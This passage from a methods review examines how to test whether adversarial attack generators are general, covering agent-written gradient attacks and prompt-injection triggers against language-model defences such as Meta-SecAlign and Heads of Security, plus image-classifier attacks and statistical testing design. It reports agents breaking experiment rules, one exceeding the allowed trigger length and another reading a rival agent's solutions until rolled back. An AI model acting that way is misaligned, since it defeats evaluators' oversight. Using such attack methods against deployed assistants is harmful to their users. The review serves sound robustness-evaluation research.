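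Version 13 achieved a very low loss on the task as the researchers defined it and stayed within the permitted budget, so it did not cheat in the way the chained runs did. An evaluator who wanted to force an undefended model to output random tokens would have had good reason to choose it.

### Recombination and tuning

Most of the agents' progress came from combining parts of published methods and adjusting their settings. The few new ideas that Panfilov and colleagues found were mainly ways to escape when a search gets stuck. Claude and Kimi K2.6, a model from another developer, independently arrived at the same combination of two published methods, and their versions differed only in a few numerical choices. The researchers suspect that this combination is a local optimum, meaning that any small change makes it worse.

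To measure how much the agents relied on earlier work, the researchers repeated the Qwen experiment with GCG as the only starting method. Claude's best development loss was 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it had all 33 methods. The agents could still find earlier work on the internet, and Claude found another published method there and downloaded a small model to run it. GPT-5.5 mostly adjusted GCG's settings and lowered its loss only to 6.03.

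The agents' algorithms may therefore get some of their generality from the published methods they combine, which human researchers had already designed and tested on many models. The researchers who ran the agents think the lack of novelty may come from their set-up, in which an agent had to run a complete attack to test any idea, however small.

### How different the new task was

Moving to Meta-SecAlign changed the prompt, the model and the defence. But the algorithms still minimised the negative log-probability of a fixed target, had white-box access and added a short trigger to the text. Their success on Meta-SecAlign is therefore evidence that they generalise across models and to one type of defence, but not evidence that they generalise to other objectives.

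All 50 instructions also used the same target, a single common word. Printing that word was the entire goal, so a low loss led almost directly to success. The problem that Geisler and colleagues described, in which a model produces the target opening and then completes the reply harmlessly, was unlikely to arise. An attacker who wants an assistant to forward a file needs it to do more than print one word.

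The search for triggers worked directly on tokens, and the researchers did not check that each trigger would produce the same tokens if written out as text. Some would not, and real attackers usually plant text, so the 100 per cent success rate may overstate how often these triggers would work outside the experiment.

Some later evidence covers other models and uses a stricter definition of success. In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) introduced a defence of the same name (HoS) that reduces the influence of untrusted text inside a model. Several of them had also worked on the agent-written attacks. They took the best attack reported by Panfilov and colleagues and had GPT-5.6 Sol develop it for 50 more rounds against a defended version of GPT-OSS-20B, another OpenAI model. The agent used six development examples, and the version the researchers selected succeeded on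 three.

They then tested this version on 100 new cases from AgentDojo, the source of the development examples, and 100 from InjecAgent, a different benchmark. Both benchmarks involve assistants that can use tools such as email. The researchers judged success by each benchmark's own test instead of looking for one word. They also ran the attack on the undefended model and on a version trained with SecAlign. Each figure is the number of operations the attack needed to succeed on half the cases.

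| Model | AgentDojo | InjecAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended or with SecAlign | 2.2 to 2.3 × 10¹⁶ | 0.85 to 0.95 × 10¹⁶ |
| With HoS | about 6 × 10¹⁶ | 3.0 × 10¹⁶ |

The attack reached 50 per cent on a benchmark and on two versions of the model that its developers had not used in those 50 rounds. It needed about three times as much compute against the defence it was designed to break as against the other two versions.

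However, the algorithm differed from the one that had succeeded on Meta-SecAlign. Shilov and colleagues also counted a case as a success if any trigger found during the search worked, which gave the attack many attempts at each case. Their results show that an agent could use six examples to adapt the earlier attack to tool-using agents, but they don't show how well the original algorithm would have done on that task.

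## One fixed attack against attacks tailored to each defence

Shilov and colleagues had an agent redevelop an existing attack for the defence they were testing. Researchers who test image classifiers have long disagreed about whether to tailor an attack to each defence. Some want a standard attack that can be used on any defence without adjustment, because people often adjust attacks badly by hand and results from different attacks are hard to compare. Others don't trust any fixed attack, because a defence may happen to block the one method that attack uses. Two papers from early 2020 present the two sides.

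### Four attacks with fixed settings

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combined four attacks into a suite called AutoAttack. The user supplies a model and a perturbation limit ε, and chooses no other settings. The four attacks are:

- APGD with the usual loss, which lowers the probability of the correct label
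- APGD with a loss based on a ratio of the model's scores, aimed at nine wrong labels in turn
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label
- Square Attack, a random search that reads the model's output scores and uses no gradients

AutoAttack succeeds on an image if any of the four does.

APGD is a version of PGD that adapts its step size. It starts with a step size of 2ε and checks its progress at set points. In a run of 100 steps, the first three checks come after steps 22, 41 and 57, and later ones are closer together. APGD halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since the last check and the step size did not change there. After each cut, it resumes from the best point found so far. For example, if only 15 of the first 22 steps raised the loss, APGD returns to its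 best point and continues with a step size of ε. The large early steps explore the allowed region, and the small later ones refine the result.

With the usual loss, APGD beat the best of six PGD variants on 32 of 43 models. PGD did better mainly on defences that obscured their gradients, where very large steps worked best.

Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. On 48 of the 49 models without random components, it reduced accuracy below the level reported in the original papers. The difference was more than 10 percentage points on 13 models and more than 30 on eight. On the other model, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the original result, which had been obtained using an attack with 180 restarts.

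The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, that each attack left on three of the models. Lower figures mean a stronger attack.

| Model | No attack | APGD, usual loss | APGD, ratio loss | FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained network | 87.1 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 | 47.0 |
| Network with gradients close to zero | 81.3 | 79.7 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 48.0 | 40.2 | 43.2 |
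| k-Winners-Take-All | 79.3 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 | 52.4 |

The three gradient-based attacks performed about the same on the first model. APGD with the usual loss failed almost completely on the second, and FAB did not fool the third on a single extra image. An evaluator who relied on either attack alone could have made a serious mistake. APGD with the ratio loss was the most reliable of the four and never fell more than 12 points behind the best attack.

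These models were not entirely held out. Croce and Hein chose the targeted versions of two attacks after comparing them with untargeted versions on largely the same models. But they made only a few such choices, using dozens of models, so they had little room for tuning. They also changed the suite for defences with random components, by averaging 20 gradients at each step and dropping FAB. AutoAttack did better than the original evaluations on these defences too, but it was no longer one fixed attack. Croce and Hein recommend it as a "minimal test" for new defences, so a defence that survives it may still be weak.

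### When the gradient disappears

Gradient masking occurs when a zero or misleading gradient hides nearby adversarial inputs from an attack.

Take a classifier whose input is a single number x. It computes a score s = 1 − 2x and answers "cat" if the score is positive, so its label changes at x = 0.5. It also reports a probability:

probability of "cat" = 1 / (1 + exp(−k · s))

The constant k changes how confident the probabilities look but never changes a label. An attack starts at x = 0 and can move x by up to 1 in either direction to increase the loss, which is the negative log of the probability of "cat". The gradient of this loss is 2k · (1 − probability of "cat").

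| k | Probability of "cat" at x = 0 | Gradient at x = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.54 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.0009 |
| 50 | Rounds to 100% | Rounds to 0 |

PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so with a step of 0.3 it reaches x = 0.6 in two steps when k is 1 or 10. When k is 50, a computer using 32-bit numbers rounds the gradient to exactly zero, and the search never leaves its starting point, even though the classifier is just as easy to fool. A random starting point would make the attack work about a third of the time here, because the gradient is usable once x is above roughly 0.33. A random start is much less likely to work on an image with thousands of pixels.

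Croce and Hein found the same problem in the second model in their table. Nearly every entry of its gradient was zero, and PGD became effective once they divided the model's scores by a constant. Their ratio loss makes this repair unnecessary. For an image that the model labels correctly, its untargeted form is:

ratio loss = −(highest score − second-highest score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

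Scores of 50, 20 and 10 give −30/40, or −0.75, and so do scores of 5, 2 and 1. Multiplying all the scores by a constant therefore can't hide the gradient.

A fixed attack can include a remedy like this only for kinds of masking that its designers anticipated. The third model, k-Winners-Take-All, masks its gradients by design, and in a different way. Each layer keeps its k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. A small change in the input can alter which outputs are kept, so the loss jumps and the gradient at one point is a poor guide to the loss nearby. Square Attack, which needs no gradients, did best against it.

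### Thirteen defences broken by hand

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences and reduced the accuracy of each to well below what its original paper claimed. Nearly all the original evaluations had included an adaptive attack, but researchers often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without considering what the new defence required.

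For each defence, Tramèr and colleagues read the paper and the code, guessed why the first evaluation might have missed something, and wrote a new loss to test the guess. If the attack failed, they used what they had learned to revise it. They grouped the lessons into six themes, and most defences illustrate more than one:

| Lesson | Defences that illustrate it |
|---|---|
| Attack the full defence, including any preprocessing | 7 |
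| Find the few components that matter and target them | 6 |
| Change the objective to one that is easier to optimise | 6 |
| Make sure that a better loss really means a stronger attack | 5 |
| Try other optimisers and settings | 5 |
| Use a strong adaptive attack in adversarial training | 3 |

No lesson applies to more than seven of the thirteen defences. Some lessons also conflict, so an evaluator has to decide whether to attack the whole defence or concentrate on one part, which requires some understanding of how the defence works.

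The fourth lesson is the hardest to build into a fixed attack. Suppose a defence rejects any image that the classifier labels with more than 99 per cent confidence, because adversarial inputs often produce extreme confidence. A standard attack raises the probability of a wrong label to 70, then 90, then 99.9 per cent, and the defence then rejects the image. A better optimiser would only get the image rejected sooner. An attack that aimed for 80 per cent would succeed, but its designer would have to know about the confidence rule. Geisler and colleagues later found a similar mismatch in GCG between the loss and the attack's success.

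Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". Their results are strong evidence that no single attack they knew of would have broken all thirteen defences, but weaker evidence against automation, because a program could also choose a different attack for each defence. They also say that the necessary techniques were already well known and that evaluators had failed to apply them properly. If the difficulty is in choosing and combining known techniques, a computer search might be able to do at least some of the choosing and combining.

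### A program that assembles the attack

Yao, Bielik and colleagues built such a search, called A³, in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021). They divided existing adaptive attacks into three kinds of component: the attack algorithm with its settings, the loss, and changes to the network that make it easier to attack. Such a change might remove a layer, or replace it with a smooth approximation only when computing gradients. A³ builds adversarial inputs on the altered network but counts only those that fool the original.

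The search first uses APGD to compare the possible changes to the network. It then tests 64 combinations of algorithm, loss and settings on 100 images and keeps the best 16. It doubles the number of images and keeps the best four, then doubles it again and keeps the best one. It repeats the process on images that the chosen attack did not break, until it has a sequence of three attacks.

Yao and colleagues compared A³ with AutoAttack on 24 defended models. On ten of them, A³ found adversarial inputs for an additional 3.0 to 50.8 per cent of images. On the other 14, it was about as strong as AutoAttack and typically twice as fast. The table gives the models' accuracy under each attack, in per cent.

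| Defence | AutoAttack | A³ |
|---|---|---|
| Five leading adversarially trained models | 57.1 to 62.8 | Within 0.1 points of AutoAttack |
| A classifier with little robustness | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| The same classifier with image compression and distorted output scores | 15.3 | 5.2 |
| The same classifier with random rotation of the image | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| A model that rejects suspicious images | 77.6 | 39.5 |

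The second and third rows come close to a controlled experiment on gradient masking. Adding two components to a weak classifier raised its measured accuracy by ten points under AutoAttack. A³ removed the component that distorted the scores, and the gain disappeared. Yao and colleagues had given AutoAttack smooth approximations of ordinary non-differentiable components, so it did not fail for lack of a way around them.

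Tailoring the attack made almost no difference for the adversarially trained models, which improve the training procedure without changing the network's design. It mattered much more for defences that add a new component. A fixed attack may therefore be adequate for comparing two training methods but misleading for a defence unlike those the attack's designers knew.

One of the ten large improvements depended on extra time. With the standard time limit, A³ lowered the accuracy of an adversarially trained k-Winners-Take-All model to 63.6 per cent, only slightly below the 64.9 per cent under AutoAttack. With a limit of 30 seconds per image for each attack, at least ten times the standard, A³ lowered it to 17.7 per cent. The search took 1,548 minutes and the final attack 2,280, compared with 157 minutes for AutoAttack. The largest improvement, 50.8 points, was on the model that rejects suspicious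 images, after the researchers allowed A³ eight attacks in sequence instead of three. The researchers therefore still adjusted the search by hand, although A³ chose the attacks automatically.

Yao and colleagues also tested whether A³ could break a defence without the handmade attack that had already broken it. In three such cases, A³ reduced accuracy to 26.9, 2.3 and 3.1 per cent, compared with 31.6, 0.2 and 0 per cent for the handmade attacks. It found a substitute each time, and in the first case, with the longer sequence, a better one. This is encouraging, but the defences were not fully held out, because Yao and colleagues built their list of components by studying published adaptive attacks, including those of Tramèr and colleagues, who had already broken some of the same defences. Yao and colleagues say A³ automates only part of the process, and they expect people to keep inventing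 new kinds of attack.

### Agents on tidy and untidy code

A³ can only combine components it has been given, whereas a language-model agent can read a defence's code and write any attack. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests how well agents do this for image defences. The agent receives the code and 1,000 images, and must alter the images within a set limit. It breaks the defence if the model's accuracy on the altered images falls below half its normal value.

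The benchmark has 51 implementations of real defences, mostly from public research code. Another 24 come from a self-study course whose designers rewrote published defences to make them easy to analyse. In July 2025 a later version of the study, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), added the last two rows of this table:

| Agent's language model | Exercise-style defences broken | Real defences broken |
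|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

In the first version, the best agent on the exercises broke 75 per cent of them, and a different agent did best on the real defences, breaking 21 per cent. The older Claude model broke 18 exercises to the other agent's 13, but only six real defences to its 11. Chance could explain that reversal, but the gap between exercises and real code is much too large to be chance, and it remained wide in the later version. All these scores are for models from 2025 or earlier, so current agents may do considerably better.

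Most of the gap seems to come from programming, not from the search for adversarial inputs. The researchers gave the agent four tasks in order, and recorded how far it got on the 51 real defences with Claude 3.7 Sonnet:

| Task | Defences on which the agent succeeded |
|---|---|
| Run the defended model on an image | 31 |
| Compute a gradient through it | 22 |
| Make an attack with one gradient step work | 13 |
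| Make an attack with many steps work | 11 |

Half of the 40 failures came before the agent had a model it could attack. The agents broke none of the 16 defences written in the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because they kept calling functions that this version does not have. Excluding those 16 would raise Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate on real defences from 21 to 31 per cent. Other failures involved gradient masking. In one case, the agent could not differentiate part of a defence, so it wrote a replacement that just added up the pixels, which let the attack run but gave it a useless gradient.

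An agent's success rate on tidy code is therefore a poor predictor of how often it will break defences as their developers released them. The two sets also contain different defences, and some of the real ones may be inherently harder to break. A cleaner test would use the same defences both tidied and as released.

Agents have since written stronger attack algorithms for language models in the *Claudini* experiments. Panfilov and colleagues regard their work as a step towards fully automated testing that adapts to each defence. But their agents started with a library of earlier methods and a ready-made evaluation script, so they didn't have to do much of the work that agents had failed at on the real image defences.

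### Fixed attacks on language-model defences

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that attacks tailored to each of 12 language-model defences succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. Earlier evaluations of most of these defences, using fixed or weak attacks, had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers chose whichever method they expected to work best against each defence, so the study does not test whether GCG, or any other single algorithm, generalises.

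### What must stay fixed when the attack changes

Tailoring adds a second function in front of the attack generator:

attack generator = R(defence, tuning data, redesign budget)

The redesign procedure R takes a defence and returns an attack generator for it, which may be useless against any other defence. R is general if, with its settings unchanged, it keeps producing successful generators for defences that played no part in its design. AutoAttack is the simplest case, in which R returns the same four attacks every time. A³ is a better example of a procedure that could be general in this sense. A human expert also turns defences into attacks, but learns something from each defence and can't be reset to repeat the test fairly.

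For a program such as A³, the settings to hold fixed include the list of components, the number of trials, the length of the attack sequence and the time limits. For an agent, they also include the language model, its instructions and tools, the earlier attacks it can consult, and the rules for when a person may step in. The objective and the judge should follow the same rule for every defence. The compute budget must cover both the redesign and the final attack. In the k-Winners-Take-All case with the longer time limit, the two stages of A³ together took about 24 times as long as AutoAttack.

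Developers can easily break these conditions while appearing to improve the method. Suppose a search tool fails on the third defence in a study, and its developers add the component that would have broken it. They do the same after failures on the sixth and ninth. The final tool breaks all ten defences, but the tenth is the only one the developers had not seen before they built that version. The additions may well be worthwhile, which the developers can show by running the final version on other defences.

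Fixed and tailored attacks can also serve different purposes in the same evaluation. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes RobustBench, a leaderboard of more than 120 defended models that lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack beside its best known accuracy under attack. The AutoAttack figure compares models under one procedure, while the best known figure can reflect stronger attacks but also depends on how hard anyone has tried to break each model.

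An evaluator who only wants to know whether one defence has a weakness can ignore most of these conditions, because a valid adversarial input proves the weakness whatever method produced it. The conditions matter when the attack fails, because a tailored procedure's failure is evidence of robustness only if the same procedure, with the same budget, has found weaknesses in comparable defences that its designers had not seen.

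## How to test whether a method is general or tuned

An evaluator can test an attack generator only on a sample of models, prompts and defences. How far the result generalises depends on how the evaluator chose that sample and how much of it the generator's designers had already seen. A theorem about search algorithms shows why no sample can support a claim that a generator works everywhere.

### What the no-free-lunch theorem covers

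Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that no search algorithm beats any other on average over all possible problems. In their framework, a problem is a function f that assigns a loss to every input. The set of inputs and the set of possible losses are both finite. An algorithm looks at the losses of the inputs it has tried so far and chooses a new input to try. For any two algorithms a₁ and a₂, and any number of tries m:

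Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂)

Here d is the ordered list of losses found, and each sum runs over every possible function f. Repeated tries of the same input don't count. The theorem applies to any measure of performance that depends only on d, such as the lowest loss found, but not to running time.

Suppose there are three inputs, A, B and C, each with a loss of 0 or 1. There are then eight possible loss functions. One algorithm always tries A and then B. Another tries C first, then A if the loss at C was 0 and B if it was 1. Each finds a loss of 0 within two tries on exactly six of the eight functions, and so would any other algorithm.

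The theorem covers algorithms that learn about an input only by trying it, so it does not strictly cover gradient-guided search, where the gradient also gives information about untried inputs. If trying A also revealed which of B and C had the lower loss, an algorithm could find a loss of 0 on seven of the eight functions, failing only on the one that has none. Real gradients are less reliable, and they may not help at all on a network that masks them. Wolpert and Macready exclude an older method, branch and bound, for a similar reason, because it uses the costs of partial solutions.

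Averaging over all functions also gives most of the weight to problems that never arise in practice. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, describe a sharper version of the theorem. All algorithms perform equally over a set of functions if and only if the functions are equally likely and the set is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling a function's losses among the inputs always gives another function in the set. Shuffling an image classifier's losses would usually give unrelated losses to two photographs that differ by one pixel, which rarely happens with real classifiers. Igel and Toussaint think practical problems are unlikely to form a closed set.

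Researchers disagree about whether the theorem extends to functions of real numbers. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) concludes that it does not, except in a few extreme cases. *Continuous Lunches Are Not Free* (Vose, 2015) responds to a similar claim by arguing that the theorem does extend if non-measurable functions, which are very irregular, are allowed. The dispute matters little for attack generators, because digital images and token sequences of limited length have finitely many possible values.

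The theorem therefore does not make a general attack generator impossible. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, warns against reading it as a claim that all problems are equally likely. He emphasises that an algorithm's performance depends on how well it fits the problems it is used on. Wolpert and Macready point out that the structure of real problems justifies a particular algorithm only if someone knows what that structure is and the algorithm uses it. For example, PGD suits losses that change smoothly with the pixels.

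A claim of generality must specify a range of settings, because nobody can test the claim that a generator works on anything. One testable claim is that a generator can make open chat models with 1 to 30 billion parameters produce a chosen sentence, using a 20-token trigger and at most 10¹⁷ operations per attack.

### How many tasks are enough

*A PAC Approach to Application-Specific Algorithm Selection* (Gupta and Roughgarden, 2015) treats choosing an algorithm as a learning problem. Problems come from an unknown distribution, and each candidate algorithm gets a score on each problem. The learner runs every candidate on a random sample of problems and keeps the one with the best average score. The paper analyses how large the sample must be for that candidate to be nearly the best on new problems from the same distribution.

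One example is choosing the step size in gradient descent. The required sample size grows roughly with the cube of the maximum number of steps. The proof requires a convex, smooth loss and some guaranteed progress at every step. A neural network's loss does not generally meet these conditions, so only the framework carries over to attack generators.

Their general bound contains an unspecified constant, but a standard argument gives exact numbers for a choice among K configurations. Let each score lie between 0 and 1, and let n be the number of independent tasks, where a task is a whole setting, such as one model with one goal. Let e be the largest acceptable error in an average score, and d the acceptable probability of exceeding it. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent values is likely to stray from its expected value. For one configuration, it gives:

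P(the average is off by e or more) ≤ 2 · exp(−2ne²)

The probability that at least one of K configurations is off by that much is at most K times as large. Keeping it below d requires:

2K · exp(−2ne²) ≤ d, so n ≥ ln(2K/d) / (2e²)

With d = 0.05 and e = 0.1, testing one frozen generator requires ln(40)/0.02 tasks, which rounds up to 185. Choosing among 100 configurations requires ln(4,000)/0.02 tasks, which rounds up to 415. The last row below corresponds to the tuning by Panfilov and colleagues, who ran 100 trials on each of 25 published methods.

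| Configurations compared | Tasks needed for a margin of 0.1 | Tasks needed for a margin of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 185 | 738 |
| 100 | 415 | 1,659 |
| 2,500 | 576 | 2,303 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of tasks needed, while going from one configuration to 100 only slightly more than doubles it. Each configuration's measured average can be off by up to the margin, so with a margin of 0.1, the winner's true average could be as much as 0.2 below that of the best configuration in the set.

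The bound also assumes that all K configurations existed before anyone saw a score. An agent that writes each new version after reading the last result is in effect choosing among all the versions it might have written, far more than the 100 it did write. Freezing the chosen version and testing it on fresh tasks fixes this, because K is then 1 no matter how long the search took.

These numbers are worst-case guarantees. Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the scores and the independence of the tasks, so it covers even a generator that succeeds completely on half the tasks and fails completely on the rest. The usual normal approximation requires about 96 tasks in that case, and about 35 for a generator that succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks. Multiplying by K is also conservative, because similar configurations tend to err on the same tasks. An evaluator who only wants to know which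 of two generators is better can run both on the same tasks, which cancels out much of the variation in difficulty.

Even a large set of tasks can't show that a method is general if the tasks don't represent the range the claim covers. Researchers have no complete list of chat models to sample from, and they tend to pick popular ones that fit on their hardware.

Wolpert points out that, over all possible problems, choosing the algorithm with the worst score on held-out data works as well as choosing the one with the best. Trusting a held-out test therefore means assuming that future problems resemble the tested ones. Wolpert remarks that nobody disputes this assumption in practice, but it is weaker for attack generators than for most algorithms, because developers design new defences to defeat known attacks.

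### Prompts are not tasks

Attack studies usually test many prompts on few models. A generator that suits a model will tend to succeed on most of the prompts for that model, so each extra prompt adds little new information. The within-task correlation ρ measures this overlap. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between tasks. When every task has the same number of prompts:

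effective number of prompts = total prompts / (1 + (prompts per task − 1) · ρ)

If a test uses four tasks of 50 prompts each, and outcomes within a task have a correlation of ρ = 0.3, the 200 prompts are equivalent to 200 / (1 + 49 × 0.3), or about 13, independent prompts. For a success rate near 50 per cent, the 95 per cent margin of error is then about ±27 percentage points, compared with ±7 for 200 independent prompts.

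More prompts per task would barely help. With 1,000 prompts for each of the four tasks, the effective number would still be about 13. Spreading the original 200 prompts over 40 tasks would raise it to about 91. The ρ of 0.3 is only an illustration. An evaluator would have to estimate it from the results, and four tasks are too few to do that well.

A generator can also succeed on every model in a small sample and still fail on many others. If it failed to reach a preset threshold on 45 per cent of all models, it would still pass on all five models in a random sample about 5 per cent of the time, because 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. After five passes out of five, the true failure rate could therefore be as high as about 45 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Lowering that limit to 10 per cent takes 29 models with no failures. The evidence is weaker still if the developers made all five models from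 the same base weights.

### Freeze the generator, then choose the tests

Freezing the generator before its designers see the test tasks can prevent many problems that larger samples cannot. The designers first fix the code and all settings, including the rule for choosing any setting that may vary, such as trigger length. Somebody else then chooses the test tasks, or at least reveals them only after the freeze.

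The test should hold out whole tasks and whole model families, because new prompts for a familiar model leave most of the setting unchanged. The evaluator has to decide in advance what counts as a family. Panfilov and colleagues describe Llama 3 as unrelated to the models their agent worked on, although those included Llama 2, and Meta developed both. Under a stricter definition, both new models in their random-target test were related to development models. The held-out tasks should also differ in kind, since a shortcut such as GPT-5.5's, which worked on any random target, could pass a test on new examples of the same task.

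Researchers have already used held-out tasks in this way to compare training algorithms, the procedures that adjust a network's weights. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) introduced AlgoPerf, a benchmark in which each algorithm must train several networks to a set standard as quickly as possible on the same hardware. AlgoPerf has 24 variants of its fixed tasks, three for each, and includes randomised tasks to simulate new problems.

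*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) describes the first AlgoPerf competition, which received 18 submissions. The competition also tested algorithms on held-out variants of its fixed tasks, which made small changes such as a different activation function or normalisation layer. Results on the variants did not add to an algorithm's score, but an algorithm lost its score on the original task if it failed on a variant or took more than four times as long as the fastest entry.

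This rule had a large effect on one task, predicting the properties of molecules. In the category that allowed tuning, four submissions and the organisers' own baseline reached the target on the original task but were too slow on the variant, so they lost their scores. Distributed Shampoo, the winner in that category, used 18 per cent of the time limit on the original and 19 per cent on the variant.

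A test of attack generators could adopt the same rule. A success rate on one chat model would count only if the frozen generator also worked on a variant revealed later, perhaps with a different prompt template or trigger position. This would catch generators that depend on small details of the setting, but it would not replace testing on new model families.

Such tests take a lot of computing time. Scoring one submission in the category that allowed tuning took an average of about 3,469 hours on a machine with eight graphics processors. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reports later results for 13 algorithms. Each had to use one configuration on nine fixed tasks, except that the number of training examples processed at once could differ between tasks. The top-ranked algorithm reached the target on only six of the nine.

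### Match compute and plot the whole curve

Attacks do very different kinds of work, so equal numbers of steps or queries are not equal compute budgets. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) compares attacks by counting arithmetic operations. A forward pass of L tokens through a model with N parameters takes about 2NL operations, and a backward pass takes about twice as many. The count includes operations by the model under attack, any model that helps to write prompts, and the judge.

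By this count, one GCG step in Ehghaghi and colleagues' experiments took about 131 forward passes for the search alone, because it checked 128 candidates and computed a gradient. An attack that inserts the request into a handwritten template needs only one reply from the model per step, plus the judge's verdict. They then plot how the share of requests on which an attack has succeeded rises with the average compute it has used so far. The compute at which the curve reaches 50 per cent is a convenient summary.

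They compared two versions of Qwen2.5, with about 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, on 200 requests. The compute figures are in trillions of operations.

| Attack | Compute to 50% success, 0.5B model | Compute to 50% success, 7B model | Success after ten steps, 0.5B model | Success after ten steps, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 20.0 | 399.7 | 99% | 73% |
| Handwritten templates | 8.2 | 22.8 | 99% | 94% |

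A fixed limit on operations allows fewer steps on a larger model, so a search rule may appear to generalise badly when it has only had fewer steps to work with. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that larger models are much better protected against GCG than against templates. GCG did succeed less often on the larger model, but much of the twentyfold rise in its compute comes from the model's size, since each pass through a model with about 15 times as many parameters takes about 15 times as much compute. Reporting the number of steps as well as operations would show whether a method generalises badly or just ran for fewer steps.

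The budget can also be too small for the attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues stopped every attack after ten steps, and GCG did not reach 50 per cent success on Qwen3-4B. An example recipe by Ben-Tov and Sharif runs GCG for 500 steps, so the ten-step result is weak evidence about what a full run would achieve.

The ranking of two attack generators could depend on the compute budget, so the evaluator should choose several budgets before the test and report the success rate at each one. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that the ranking of two target models did. They used an attack in which one language model repeatedly rewrites a request after seeing the target's reply. At low compute, the attack succeeded less often against Qwen3-4B than against a version with extra safety training, but at higher compute it succeeded more often against Qwen3-4B.

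Each combination of model and attack was run with ten seeds, and the confidence intervals for the success rates are mostly one to three percentage points either way. Those intervals reflect variation between seeds and between requests, but not the variation between models that a claim of generality has to allow for.

A generator may still adapt its settings to each new task, provided the search counts against its budget. AlgoPerf applied this rule in the 2026 results, where an algorithm could try different settings during training but the time spent trying them was counted. Averages such as global optimality or mean rank can summarise the scores, and the evaluator should also report the lowest score on any held-out task.

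### Baselines, controls and seeds

A new generator and the older ones it is meant to beat should get the same development tasks, number of trials and tuning compute. Otherwise the comparison may measure how much work went into each. In the 2026 AlgoPerf ranking of training algorithms, second place went to AdEMAMix, a fairly new method, but its settings made it practically identical to the long-established AdamW. Kasimbeg and colleagues describe the entry as just a very well-tuned AdamW, and it ranked above Muon and several other newer methods.

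The evaluation program has to enforce the limits, especially when agents do the tuning. One agent used by Panfilov and colleagues gave its algorithm a longer trigger than the rules allowed. Another found a different agent working on the same computers, read its solutions and tried to build on them. The researchers had to stop that run and roll it back to an earlier point.

The test also needs controls to identify the source of an attack's success. A random-search control picks candidates at random instead of using the gradient and keeps everything else the same, including the number of candidates re-checked per step. A no-attack control removes the trigger and the search but keeps the template and the number of judged replies. The number of replies has to match because false approvals add up over repeated tries.

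Evaluators should report every seed, including runs that crashed or ran out of time. In the first AlgoPerf competition, the score was the median of five repetitions, so an algorithm had to reach the target in at least three. On one image-classification task, two submissions and the baseline reached the target at least once but in fewer than three repetitions, so a table of best runs would have listed them as successes.

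The median describes what a user can expect from one run, but an attacker who can try repeatedly needs only one success. Readers can estimate the success rate for one run or for repeated runs if they have the result for every seed.

The evaluator must also fix the judge and the threshold for success in advance. When Kasimbeg and colleagues recalculated the 2026 ranking with targets relaxed by 12 per cent, one version of Muon rose from sixth place to first. An evaluator who chose the threshold after seeing the results could therefore have chosen the winner. Relaxing every target by the same percentage also made some tasks far easier than it made others. With targets relaxed by 10 per cent, the baseline needed about 5 per cent of its original time on one task and about 75 per cent on another.

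### Reading the result

The table lists possible results for a frozen generator and what each would show. Several could occur in the same test.

| Result | What it would show |
|---|---|
| It succeeds on held-out tasks and model families, and beats equally tuned baselines and both controls | It is general over the named range of settings, with a margin of error that depends on the number of tasks |
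| It succeeds on new prompts but fails on new tasks | It suits the task on which its designers developed it |
| It succeeds on new model families but only with the original objective | It is general across models, but not across objectives |
| It succeeds only after retuning | The search rule is adaptable, but the frozen generator is not general. The retuning procedure may be general if it works on further held-out tasks with its own rules unchanged and its compute counted |
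| Its rank among generators is stable, but its absolute success rate falls | It is a sensible first choice for a new task, but earlier success rates do not predict the new one, and its failure is weak evidence that a model is robust |
| It beats the baselines at their original settings but not after equal tuning | Its advantage came from tuning |
| It does no better than random search with equal compute | The test found no benefit from the gradient. The re-check, the template or the budget may explain the success |
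| It does no better than the no-attack control | The model's ordinary behaviour or the judge's errors explain the apparent success |
| A few seeds succeed and most fail | It can find adversarial inputs but is unreliable, so one failed run is poor evidence of robustness |
| It leads only at the largest budget | The ranking applies only to evaluators and attackers with that much compute |
| Every generator fails on a new task | The model may be robust or the generators too weak. A version of the task with a known solution can show whether they are too weak |
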